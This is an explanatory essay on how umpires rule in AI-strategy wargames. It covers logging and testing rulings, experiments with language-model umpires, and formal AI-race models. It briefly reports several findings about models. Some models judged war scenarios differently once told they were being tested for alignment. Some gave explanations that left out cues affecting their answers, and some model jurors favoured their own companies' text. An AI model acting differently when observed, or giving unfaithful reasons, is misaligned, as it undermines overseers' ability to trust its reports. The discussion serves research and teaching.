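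Organisers could easily test the finding by scoring every team on how well the world does, hiding which turn is the last, and letting teams wait three months at a time. If half of all teams would wait under those rules, the chance that none did in five games is 1 in 32. Five games without a delay would therefore be good evidence that the haste doesn't come from the scoring or the calendar. If some teams did wait, the organisers could restore the old rules one at a time to find out which had mattered.

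### What a game with built-in findings is good for

Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004), in *Wargame Pathologies*, judge a war game by whether it meets its objectives. Intelligence Rising is mainly for teaching, and if a game is meant to teach ministers how fast companies can move, its designers have good reason to make the companies fast. But Weuve and colleagues add that a game can meet its objectives and still have harmful side effects. An example would be policymakers treating the companies' speed in the game as evidence of how fast real companies move.

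Gruetzemacher and colleagues are more open about this risk than most game designers. They write that, as designers and facilitators, they pushed the story in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly, and they would like other teams to build similar games so the results can be compared. In debriefs they told players that the timeline was deliberately fast. Yet they recommend coordination to governments and companies partly because good endings in the game almost always required it, and the game's separate safety rolls help explain why.

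Players can also challenge a ruling, and in at least 39 of the 43 games some of them knew the field well. Their objections can help correct an umpire who misjudges how a company or a ministry works. But players can't object to a rule they never see, such as one that decides whether two labs share a safety roll. Umpires also have a reason to discount objections because, as Rubel observes, players often "fight the scenario" to protect themselves in case they lose.

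A game can still show that something is possible without showing that it is likely. If a stolen model wrecks a treaty in a single game, and each step is plausible, the players have learned about a danger they might have overlooked, however much the rules encouraged it. Rubel gives an example from the 1920s and 1930s, when games at the Naval War College repeatedly indicated that an American fleet on its way to relieve the Philippines would need bases in the Mariana, Caroline and Marshall islands. Many officers preferred to sail straight from Pearl Harbor, and the navy took years to abandon that idea completely. Once the games had drawn attention to the islands, the officers could check the distances and fuel for themselves without having to trust the umpires.

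## How can an umpire's judgement be written down and tested?

An umpire who rules by judgement still applies rules, even if nobody has written them down. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises a talk by Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication for the Naval War College's large games. He argued that experts apply internal rules built from experience, and that this experience varies greatly between experts. It can also be limited. Pellegrino doubted that anyone could really tell him how to fight off 20 bombers at sea, and umpires of AI games often have even less experience to draw on.

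An organiser can recover much of this internal rule set from a good record of the rulings, but many games have no such record. In *Beyond the Matrix* (2023), Dstl, the British Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, warns that umpires who rule quickly may judge similar actions very differently between games, or even within one. If they also keep poor records, analysts will struggle to work out why something happened and how easily it could have turned out differently.

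### Before play

The organiser first lists the state variables, what can change each one, and what cannot happen. Here is part of such a list for an invented game about a treaty that limits training runs:

| State variable | What can change it | What cannot happen |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab's computing power | Purchases, export controls, sabotage | It more than doubles in one turn |
| Each lab's best AI system | Training runs, theft | It gets worse |
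| What governments know about rival labs | Inspections, spying, leaks | A secret run comes to light without a dice roll |
| Who leads each country | Elections | A leader falls between elections |

The last column is the hardest to fill in, because people rarely notice what they have left out. For each entry, the organiser should note whether it is a belief about the world or a shortcut to save time. The rule about leaders is a shortcut, and it excludes coups, resignations and impeachments. If a player attempts something that the list doesn't cover, the umpire can still allow it, and the organiser then adds it to the list.

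Simulation builders have a standard for this kind of description. Volker Grimm and colleagues published the ODD protocol ("overview, design concepts, details") in 2006 so that scientists could rebuild each other's simulations from the written account. An ODD description covers a model's purpose, state variables, time scale, starting conditions and order of events, and the details of each process. The order of events is easy to forget in a game, but it can determine whether a security upgrade comes in time to stop a theft in the same turn.

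The organiser should decide what to record while designing the rules. *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework* describes how the lead designer and lead analyst at Britain's Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub work together on the game and on a plan for capturing its data, and test both in playtests. An analyst who joins later may find that nobody recorded the data the analysis needs.

### During play

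For every ruling, the log should contain the relevant part of the game state, the move, the probability, the dice roll, the outcome and the reason. The umpire has to state the probability before the roll, because a surprising result could change how they remember the odds.

The umpire should log each probability as a number rather than a word such as "unlikely". Mouat (2025), in *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, recommends asking for a percentage even when somebody calls an event "definite" or "impossible", and notes that no adjective means a 30% chance to most people. He also distinguishes several kinds of success and failure, from a normal success to an "unfortunate" one and from a common failure to a disaster. The umpire should therefore also describe success and failure before the roll, because otherwise an umpire who dislikes a successful roll can cancel it by deciding that the success achieved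 very little.

The following log is invented. All five rulings are about whether a government detects a rival's secret training run. The umpire rolls a number from 1 to 100, and the government detects the run if the roll is no higher than the stated chance.

| Ruling | State | Move | Chance of detection | Roll | Outcome | Umpire's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No inspections | Small run | 10% | 64 | Hidden | Only a leak could expose it |
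| 2 | Inspections | Small run | 30% | 41 | Hidden | Inspectors may notice the use of electricity |
| 3 | No inspections | Large run | 30% | 22 | Detected | Customers notice that the lab is short of chips |
| 4 | Inspections | Large run | 50% | 73 | Hidden | Inspectors or customers could notice |
| 5 | No inspections | Small run, third turn | 25% | 18 | Detected | The other teams have had little to do |

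An umpire may not have time to write all this. Pellegrino's umpires typically have about two hours per move when a game has two moves a day, and in one large game the players submitted an average of 683 orders per move. Sorting the orders can take a third of the time, which would leave 80 minutes for rulings, at more than eight orders a minute. AI games are far smaller. In Intelligence Rising, four teams taking two actions each per round take 48 actions in six rounds, besides their research rolls. A second person can log these while the umpire talks to the players, and add longer reasons during breaks.

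### From rulings to rules

After the game, the organiser groups similar rulings and looks for a rule that would have produced them. The first four rulings in the invented log fit a simple rule that starts at 10%, adds 20 percentage points if there are inspections, and adds another 20 if the run is large.

Another rule fits almost as well. It treats leaks, inspectors and customers as independent ways to discover the run. Leaks have a 10% chance of exposing it. Inspections raise the total to 30%, so inspectors must have about a 22% chance of finding a run that leaks don't expose, and the same goes for customers. The chance of detecting a large run under inspection is then 1 − 0.90 × 0.78 × 0.78, or about 45%, close to the umpire's 50%. The two rules differ more as clues accumulate. With five clues of this strength on top of leaks, the first rule gives an impossible 110%, while the second gives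 about 74%. To find out which rule is closer to the umpire's thinking, the organiser can ask the umpire about such a case, even though it never came up in play.

Ruling 5 doesn't fit either rule. The state and the move match ruling 1, apart from the run's age, but the chance is 25% instead of 10%. If the umpire had written that each extra month gives more people a chance to talk, the rule would need a term for time. But the recorded reason is about keeping the players busy, so the ruling belongs in a separate list of those the umpire made for the sake of the game. The roll of 18 exposed the treaty violation at 25%, but the run would have stayed hidden at 10%. An analyst without the log might have concluded that secret projects tend to leak, when the umpire had raised the chance to liven up the afternoon.

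The organiser then shows the rule to the umpire, who corrects it and gives a range for each number. Suppose the umpire settles on 5% to 15% for leaks, 10 to 30 points for inspections and 15 to 25 points for a large run. For a large run under inspection, the simple rule then gives 30% to 70%, so the umpire was much less certain than the 50% in the log suggested.

Umpires may also say that an effect depends on the starting position. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Influence Wargaming Handbook* includes a scale of public support for a government. An attempt to change people's minds has an 80% chance of working in the middle of the scale but only a 30% chance at either end. An AI game could use the same rule for public fear of AI, since a small accident should move undecided people more than committed ones.

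Burns and colleagues report that umpires at Halsey Alfa, a research programme at the Naval War College, use tables that are open to all the teams and based partly on a book of combat assessments from earlier student games. This keeps rulings consistent from one game to the next. But a mistaken ruling could also get into the book and shape later games, which would make the circularity problem worse. Each entry should therefore record whether it came from real data or from a game.

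### How much do umpires disagree?

The log records only one umpire's beliefs. To learn whether others share them, the organiser can take about 30 moves from the log, remove the probabilities, rolls and outcomes, and have several umpires rule on the moves independently. These umpires shouldn't know how the game ended, because people who know that something happened tend to overestimate how likely it was.

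Researchers who need numbers from experts use similar methods, called structured expert elicitation. In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), each expert makes a private estimate, sees the others' estimates, discusses the reasons and then makes a second private estimate. The organiser averages the second estimates. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes Mouat's faster version for professional games. Everyone estimates the odds independently and reveals their estimate at the same moment. Groups of fewer than about twenty use the median, and somebody records the spread of the estimates.

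The choice of umpires matters as much as the method. War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames* argues that a leader can decide better after hearing several biased advisers than after hearing one if, among other conditions, their biases differ and they debate their disagreements openly. Three umpires who all learned about AI from the same scenario don't meet the first condition. A panel also needs practice. Jeff Appleget of the Naval Postgraduate School told the 2022 forum that experts who can't agree quickly can put a game far behind schedule, so his team learned to test them in a playtest first.

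Small disagreements can become large over several turns. Suppose a lab hides a training run for four turns, and three umpires put the chance of detection at 5%, 10% and 30% a turn. If p is the chance per turn, the chance of detection within four turns is 1 − (1 − p)⁴:

| Umpire | Chance per turn | Chance within four turns |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 19% |
| B | 10% | 34% |
| C | 30% | 76% |

Umpire A's players would probably learn that secret projects usually succeed, and umpire C's players that they usually fail. If A and C use the same dice rolls, they reach different outcomes 25% of the time in a single turn, which is the gap between their probabilities, and 57% of the time over four turns. The average gap across all three pairs of umpires grows from 17 percentage points over one turn to 38 over four.

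The organiser also has to decide how to combine the estimates. The median, 10% a turn, gives a 34% chance of discovery over four turns, while the mean, 15%, gives 48%. If the organiser thinks one of the three umpires is right but has no idea which, averaging their four-turn figures makes more sense and gives 43%. Showing umpires the four-turn figure before they settle on a number is usually worthwhile, because an umpire who thought 10% a turn meant "probably safe" may not have expected a one-in-three chance of discovery.

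Umpires can also misjudge probabilities when the length of a turn changes. An umpire who is used to two-year turns and keeps the same 10% chance of detection per turn in a game with three-month turns raises the chance of detection within two years from 10% to 57%.

Some disagreements disappear once the umpires explain their assumptions. Umpire C may have pictured the training run in a data centre that satellites can photograph, while umpire A pictured it spread over a dozen ordinary buildings. In that case the move was too vague, and the organiser should ask players to specify the location. If the umpires still disagree after imagining the same run, the organiser can keep both values and play the game with each.

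Umpires also judge the same moves differently at different times. The organiser can measure this by asking each umpire to judge the moves again a few weeks later. If one umpire's answers shift by 8 points on average and another's by 12, a typical gap of about 10 points between the two isn't evidence that they hold different views.

Umpires can agree perfectly and still be wrong. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organiser already knows. An organiser could ask umpires to estimate how often smugglers of AI chips get caught, or to forecast events over the next few months, since there are no known cases of a hidden superintelligence to ask about. Good answers would be some reason to trust an umpire on detection, but not much reason to trust the same umpire on whether an AI is safe.

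### An experiment with 378 moves

No published experiment seems to have compared how different human umpires rule on the same moves from an AI strategy game. Intelligence Rising's three facilitators could run one in an afternoon by ruling separately on the safety of the same 30 finished AI systems.

The closest existing evidence comes from Epstein, who used language models as umpires. They judged 378 moves from nine scripted runs of a game about the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, with roles such as the lab, the investigators and a regulator. For each move, the script gave the odds the player claimed and arguments for and against, and a roll of a 20-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept the same rolls and changed only how the umpire set the odds.

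In one example, a player claimed a move had a 60% chance of success, and the die showed 10. The rulebook added 2 to the roll and required a total of 9, so the move succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was free to set its own odds, added nothing and required 12, so the move failed on the same roll.

| Method | How the umpire set the odds | Outcomes that differed from the rulebook's | Outcomes that changed when the same umpire ruled again |
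|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-rigid | Adjusted the rulebook's figure | 5% | 3% to 6% |
| Free | Chose a figure without the rulebook | 10% to 12% | 14% to 16% |
| Panel | Took the median of four free umpires | 11% | Not tested |

Umpires were far more consistent when they had a written starting point. Epstein had expected some of this, since an umpire who starts from a given number should vary less than one who starts from nothing. Under free adjudication, replacing Gemini with Anthropic's Opus 5 changed 17.5% of outcomes, but about 15% would have changed if the same umpire had ruled twice. That difference is too small to establish, from nine games, that the two models rule differently.

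The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. These changes mostly cancelled out, so the total number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. An organiser who checks a new umpire by comparing success rates would see almost no difference, even though one team may have lost a treaty and another gained a superintelligence.

One result counts against the common advice to recheck the rulings on which a panel disagrees most. The panel reversed the rulebook in 9% of cases where its members' judgements were close and in about 11% of cases where they were far apart. The first group had only 44 cases, so the small difference means little.

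The experiment doesn't show which rulings were correct, because no human wargamers have ruled on the same moves. Epstein plans to have two wargamers judge 40 of the moves without seeing the models' rulings. Epstein founded the company that made the game and sells such exercises. Human umpires may be more consistent than these models, because they remember their rulings from earlier games, or less consistent, because they get tired.

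### Which rulings matter?

A game can produce hundreds of rulings, and most of them may not affect its conclusions. An easy first step is to count how many rulings each conclusion depends on. In Epstein's game, a condition on the release of future AI agents depended on 190 of the 378 rulings, because many moves added to the support for it. The condition passed in all nine games under the rulebook, and under every model and panel the first time they ruled. Whether a new generation of agents resumed its predecessors' work depended on only 15 rulings. It did so in six games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and the number of games changed whenever the same umpire ruled again.

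A small number of rulings makes a weak foundation because an umpire might change at least one of them on a second attempt. If each of 15 rulings has an independent 15% chance of changing, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.85¹⁵, or 91%. If each has a 3% chance, the result is 37%.

The next step is to change one rule, keep everything else the same, and replay the recorded moves. Suppose the organiser of the invented game cuts the bonus for a large run from 20 points to 10. The chance of detection in ruling 3 falls from 30% to 20%, so the run now stays hidden on a roll of 22. Ruling 4 doesn't change. Because these results depend on a few rolls, the organiser should also repeat the replay with fresh dice. The five rulings produce 1.45 detections on average with the original bonus and 1.25 with the smaller one.

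Changing one rule at a time can miss effects that appear only when rules change together. If the organiser instead raises the bonus for inspections by 15 points, the chance of detection in ruling 4 becomes 65%, and a roll of 73 still leaves the run hidden. Raising only the bonus for large runs has the same effect. Raising both brings the chance to 80%, and inspectors catch the run. Once the organiser knows which few rules matter most, it makes sense to test those in pairs.

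A more serious limit of replay is that changing a ruling can remove the players' reasons for their later moves. In the invented game, suppose the government imposed sanctions after it detected the run in ruling 3, and the lab retaliated. If the replay changes that ruling so that the run stays hidden, the government has no reason to impose sanctions, the lab has no reason to retaliate, and the recorded moves no longer form a game that anyone would have played. Epstein held the moves fixed because, if players had been free to react, nobody could have separated the effect of a changed ruling from the effects of the players' responses.

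The recorded moves are reliable only up to the first change that a player would have noticed. Replay therefore works well for the final safety check, because no moves come after it, and for secrets that nobody discovers in either version. It works badly for an early ruling on a treaty, which affects everything that follows. To test such a ruling, the organiser has to bring the players back to that turn and let them continue from the new outcome.

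Asking players in advance what they would do is a weaker substitute. At the 2022 forum, the political scientist Reid Pauly described a Cold War game in which the Soviet team submitted a contingency plan for a nuclear strike. The team never got the chance to order the strike, but it still counted as the team's decision. One participant thought the umpires should have asked again when the time came, because drafting such an order is much easier than giving it.

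### Does writing rules down make the umpire less flexible?

An umpire can keep a log of rulings without playing by fixed rules. If a player proposes to merge two rival labs under the Red Cross, no table will contain the answer, and an umpire who feels bound by one may refuse a good idea. That is a strong objection to fixed rules, but an umpire who keeps a log can still allow the merger, give it a 15% chance, and write down why.

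Organisers can also treat rules recovered from earlier games as suggestions. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends what it calls deliberative adjudication, in which a fixed rule produces a provisional result and the players discuss it before settling on a final one. The discussion brings out the players' reasoning, and the organiser can record how far the final result differs from the provisional one. If umpires depart from a rule in only one game out of ten, those games were probably unusual, but if they do so in most games, the rule is wrong and the organiser should replace it.

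Dstl went further and built a new game, Contested, which it describes as essentially a matrix game with rigid adjudication. Players choose from a long list of actions, and a booklet gives the chances and effects of each, which experts reviewed in advance and designers can change. Experienced umpires can still add detail to the story. Players probably lose some freedom to invent actions, and Dstl acknowledges that it designed the outcomes to steer play towards certain situations. But anyone with the booklet can see how they do this, which is rarely possible with a free umpire.

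Another objection is that precise rulings aren't worth the effort. Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA, an American research organisation, argued at the forum that the largest error in a war game comes from the players, because people can't predict their own future decisions. In his view, better models of combat therefore add little to the story's accuracy. He may well be right about missile exchanges, where umpires already have reasonable data. But in an AI game, one ruling on whether a system is safe can decide between a good future and the end of the world, and umpires could easily differ on it by 20 points or more.

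An umpire who keeps a log and expects outsiders to read every ruling may choose numbers that are easy to defend, such as 50%, and avoid bold rulings that would have taught the players something. The organiser can reduce this pressure by publishing the log without the umpire's name.

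## Does a language model make a more transparent umpire?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, looks like an unusually open umpire. Its instructions are written down, and it can write a reason for each ruling in seconds, while a human umpire rarely has time to explain every one.

The software around the model puts the state of the game, the players' moves and the umpire's instructions into one prompt. The model returns an account of what happened and, in many designs, a list of changes to the state. *Orchestrated Reality* (2026), a paper on role-playing games, gives the example of a player walking into a tavern. The model writes a short narrative and proposes a new position for the player. Ordinary code checks that the change has the right format, that the player has permission to make it and that it breaks no rule. The software then logs the event, so anyone can replay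 the game from the start.

If a player trained an AI in secret instead, the same kind of log would show that the government found out, but not why the model made discovery likely.

### Where the assumptions are

| Place | Example | Can a reader inspect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | An order to include surprises | Yes, if the designers publish them |
| Scenario text | A briefing in which AI proves misaligned in late 2027 | Usually, since players need most of it |
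| Training data | A habit of settling disputes by negotiation | Rarely, and reading the data wouldn't reveal the habit |
| Sampling settings | How much chance goes into each answer | Yes, if somebody records them |
| Surrounding software | How much of the earlier turns the model receives | Yes, if the code is public |

In Contrary Research's *Contrary Sim*, the game set in the AI 2027 scenario, five teams each submit one to three actions a round and an AI game master decides what happens. The players' guide says the game has no dice and no luck. But language models normally choose their words partly at random, and Epstein's free umpires changed some of their outcomes on a second run. Unless the developers have removed this randomness, luck still affects the game in a way players can't see.

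A language model fills in whatever its instructions leave out. *Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield of the US Army War College, 2025) describes a student game about an invasion of Taiwan. The instructors gave a model both teams' plans and asked it to recommend an outcome, but didn't tell it how to judge. It compared the plans on risk against decisiveness, on how well they combined different kinds of forces, and on their use of allies. The instructors found that these criteria broadly matched their curriculum, which is unsurprising because they had given the model their course material. They decided the results of large battles themselves and let the model determine the losses. It reported that two amphibious brigades had lost about 70% of their strength in one failed landing. The list of units came from the game's handbook, but the article mentions no casualty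 table as the source of the 70% figure.

Clear instructions can also leave a lot to the model's judgment. When Epstein's models could adjust the rulebook's figure, Gemini 3.1 Pro left it unchanged in 93% of rulings and Opus 5 in only 16%. Someone who had read only the instructions couldn't have predicted this difference.

### Snow Globe

In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, built Snow Globe, an open-source system that plays war games in ordinary language. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes its three kinds of agent. A player, which can be a person or a model, decides what one character does. A team combines its members' answers into one. The control acts as umpire and keeps a running history of everything that has happened. Designers can give some players an incomplete history so that others can keep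 secrets.

To adjudicate, the control sends the model the players' plans with the instruction "Weave these plans into a cohesive narrative of what happens in the next month." The designers added "Include unexpected consequences" because real crises also include events that no leader ordered, such as riots.

Those two sentences make up most of the umpire's written rule. Under them, something unplanned happens every turn, but they give no probabilities and don't require a separate ruling on each move. In the published example, two peace-loving leaders offer talks over a breakaway province. Several of the province's leaders then defect, and ethnic tension flares in both countries. In a game about AI, a treaty to pause development would face a surprise every month. If each surprise had a 5% chance of ending it, the treaty would have a 46% chance of collapsing within a year.

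Hogan and Brennen tested whether the leaders' personalities affected the result. In 20 games for each pairing, armed conflict broke out once between two doves, 4 times between a dove and a hawk, and 14 times between two hawks. The difference between one and four could easily be chance. Models played both the leaders and the umpire, so the test can't show whether the conflicts came from the leaders' plans or from the umpire's rulings. The designers could separate the two causes by keeping one pair of plans fixed and having the umpire rule on it 20 times.

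When the model adjudicated badly, it most often repeated earlier output or invented plans the players had never made. An invented plan does more damage than an implausible result because it takes the decision away from the player. Hogan and Brennen still consider invention essential, since an umpire has to make up events that nobody planned.

The CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, published an account of the system in December 2025. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which six people worked with AI assistants that had personas such as Pacifist and Aggressor. Players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Probably only four people answered, since three-quarters of six isn't a whole number. Everyone who answered thought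 the assistant seemed accurate, but the reported questions were about the assistants, not the umpire's rulings.

In earlier testing, Mistral 7B, a small model, often leaned towards diplomacy even when its persona called for something else. The larger GPT-3.5 did so less. If a model also leans this way when it acts as umpire, treaties will succeed too often, and no one will be able to tell why from its instructions.

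### Four AI companies and three juries

An open-source simulation of the race to AGI puts more of its rules into code. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek compete for computing power, capital and influence, and a model from each company plays that company. Each turn represents a year. A company can take up to two of seven actions, including buying chips, lobbying its government and reducing a competitor's influence.

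Three juries share the umpire's work. Each consists of a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model.

| Jury | When it acts | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Jury of Alignment | Before the actions take effect | Whether a company's reasoning and actions fit its values and resources. After two failed revisions, the company loses its turn |
| Grand Jury | After the actions | A prosperity score for the world and an alignment score for each company |
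| MacroJury | At the end of the year | How the values of the US and China change, by at most 5 points on a scale of 100 |

The developers report that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, when used as judges, struggled with the arithmetic needed to enforce limits on resources and values, and generally gave less justification for their claims. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the arithmetic, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 still explained its decisions more fully. Ordinary code can also check a budget, and a designer who uses it doesn't have to test a model's arithmetic.

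The developers have run dozens of games, but each lasted only three turns, so they make no claims about the long run. A country's values can move by at most 15 points in three turns. The final values therefore depend heavily on the starting values, which the developers took from a language model, adjusting some by hand.

They also noticed patterns familiar from Intelligence Rising, such as companies dividing into blocs by country. But their rules tie each company's values to those of its government, so the blocs were partly built in. None of the seven actions is safety research or a treaty, so although a company can earn a high alignment score for its conduct, it can't try to make its AI safer.

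Claude improved most over its starting position. It may simply have played well, but Claude, GPT and Gemini models also served as jurors, while DeepSeek had no juror. Epstein cites a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues finding that language models tend to favour their own text. The code is public, so the developers or outsiders could test for this by replaying the same games with jurors from companies that aren't in the race.

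In its 2025 appeal, *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the AI Futures Project proposed that language models play the other characters so that nobody would have to facilitate, and it hoped to reach millions of players eventually. There was no sign of a public release by early December 2026. A human facilitator with an odd view of treaties affects about a dozen players at a time, but a single model could apply the same odd view to every player of the online game.

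### Consistency and accuracy

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates four causes of unreliable judgements by models: random variation between runs, steady biases such as a preference for the first answer, sensitivity to wording and settings, and disagreement between models. Organisers can measure random variation most easily, by asking the same question twice, but a model that gives the same answer both times can still have the other three problems.

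*Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 14 models that judged which of two answers was better. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was the most repeatable, with an agreement score of at least 0.98 out of 1 on both sets of questions. Yet on one set, swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict 37% of the time, compared with about 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. An umpire with Qwen's bias might favour whichever team's move comes first in the prompt. An organiser can check for this by shuffling the moves.

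Repeatable judgements can also be far from human ones. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B rated each answer three times and was consistent 97% of the time. But its ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.08 on reasoning tasks and 0.16 on writing, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Designers now have much stronger models, but they would still need human ratings to know whether a consistent umpire judges well.

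Open-ended decisions are harder to check because the experts disagree too. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compared a model judge with 16 human experts who rated answers to management problems. The average correlation between two experts was 0.16, while the model's correlation with the experts' combined view was 0.72. Comparing those figures overstates the model's advantage, because averaging 16 people's ratings removes much of the noise in them. If all pairs of experts agree equally well, one expert should have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other 15, which is still lower than the model's. The model also scored answers lower on at least one of the qualities rated, averaging 3.5 out of 5 against the experts' 4.6. An umpire like this could rank moves sensibly and still rule that too many of them fail.

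Language models also rarely express uncertainty. The models on Epstein's panel could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings, and their lowest stated confidence was 56%. An umpire should often be unsure when ruling on questions such as whether a superintelligence can escape from a data centre.

### Do models push games towards war or drama?

Much of the evidence on escalation concerns models as players. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a border crisis in which models played two nuclear powers. The players avoided war when they set their own goals, and again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. An earlier study by Kenneth Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations.

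Other analysts blame training data full of writing about deterrence and coercion. League and Dawson suspect the objectives that games set, but they ran each version only a few times and say the results can't settle the question. Their game also let players invent moves, while players in Payne's chose from a menu. The equivalent experiment on an umpire would keep the players' moves fixed and change only the umpire's instructions, for example by removing Snow Globe's request for unexpected consequences.

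A model can also keep a game too close to its plot. *CriticaLLM* (2026) used one model as game master for a fantasy-style role-playing game and a second to check the first. Most players found the story coherent, but most also reported that their choices had only a slight effect, and the game master often misunderstood what they were trying to do. *CriticaLLM* attributes these problems to a conflict between keeping the plot coherent and adapting it to the players. In a game based on AI 2027, a model that prioritizes a coherent plot would keep returning to the forecast, and players might conclude that no policy could have changed the outcome.

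### A thousand rulings on the same move

A model can rule on the same move a thousand times without fatigue or memory of its earlier rulings. Suppose it keeps a secret training run hidden in 70% of rulings. An estimate from twenty rulings would usually fall within 20 percentage points of the true rate, and one from a thousand within 3. The organiser can then compare the measured rate with the probability the model gives when asked. If it gives 40% but hides the run in 70% of its narratives, the 40% figure doesn't describe how it rules.

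Repeated rulings can also show which facts influence them. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of low and high values for five features, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Each model rated every scenario ten times. The difference between a model's average ratings when a feature is high and when it is low shows how much weight the model gives that feature. The chance of success had the largest effect in 17 of the 20 models.

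Chupilkin then added one sentence to the prompt: "You are tested for alignment with human values." Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and civilian victims became the most important factor in 12 models. The ranking changed mainly because the chance of success and domestic support lost influence. There was only weak evidence that models gave more weight to civilian deaths.

An organiser could use this design to study how an umpire responds to features such as inspections and the size and length of a training run. Testing five features with ten repetitions would take 320 rulings, far more than most human umpires would agree to make. The test should use exactly the same prompt as the game, because a model that is told it is being tested may apply a different rule from the one it applies in play.

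These measurements describe the model's rule, which may still be a poor guide to the world. An essay in War on the Rocks similarly argues that games played by language models provide data about the models rather than about the human behaviour behind conflicts. A model may also have learned about AI races from the scenario the game is based on, so its agreement with that scenario proves little.

The written reasons need a separate test. Chupilkin cites earlier research in which models' explanations left out cues that had affected their answers. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 studies of AI in war games and calls for more research on how to explain and interpret such systems. Organisers can already test some explanations themselves. Suppose the umpire rules that inspectors found a secret training run because it used so much electricity. The organiser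 could give the lab its own hidden power plant and ask for a thousand new rulings. If inspectors still find the run as often, electricity use probably had little to do with the original ruling.

Human umpires can also give reasons that had little to do with their decisions, and nobody can test those reasons by asking them for a thousand fresh rulings. The best argument for a model umpire is that it can be tested this way, but only while the organiser still has the same model. Epstein used a preview version of Gemini that could change without notice, and didn't record the sampling settings. A designer who wants others to be able to check the rulings years later should record the settings and use a model with downloadable weights, even if a stronger one is available online.

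## What do published race models assume about the same things?

Economists and political scientists have also written rules for AI races, as equations. Their race models describe actors who compete to build advanced AI and choose how much safety to give up for speed. With no players to make the choices, the modeller assumes that each actor does what is best for itself and looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no actor would want to change alone. To find one, the modeller has to assign a number to how much each actor wants each outcome, which a game can leave to the players to decide.

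### A leader and the team behind it

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race that later authors still build on. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's safety counts. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

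Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by going just below s − D. It then compares two payoffs:

overtake the leader: s − D

let the leader win: s(1 − e)

The follower holds back if s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so it chooses

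s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1

The paper uses the same formula. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety of 0.5. The follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to draw level, but it gains nothing by doing this, because its expected payoff from letting the leader win is also 0.2 (0.5 × (1 − 0.6)). If enmity falls to 0.3, the leader chooses full safety. If the teams are level, both choose zero safety, even when enmity is low.

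The paper also has formulas for the overall risk of disaster when teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners. With μ = 2, the formulas give:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
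| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity never lowers the risk. Extra teams usually raise it, but they can lower it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against four others. When the importance of capability (μ) is 4 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

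The risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that doesn't know it is weak, or that a rival is close, has less reason to take risks. It is less clear whether secrecy is safer than openness. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each also knows the other's.

The model's weakest assumption is that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. Two equal teams therefore give up all their safety, since each could win by being slightly less careful than the other.

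### When luck can decide the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this model for two states but let the state with the lower score win sometimes. The leader's chance of winning is

P(leader wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 wins 50% of the time if m is 0, 65% if m is 6 and 99.8% if m is 60. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches D/e, so the older model is the extreme case of this one.

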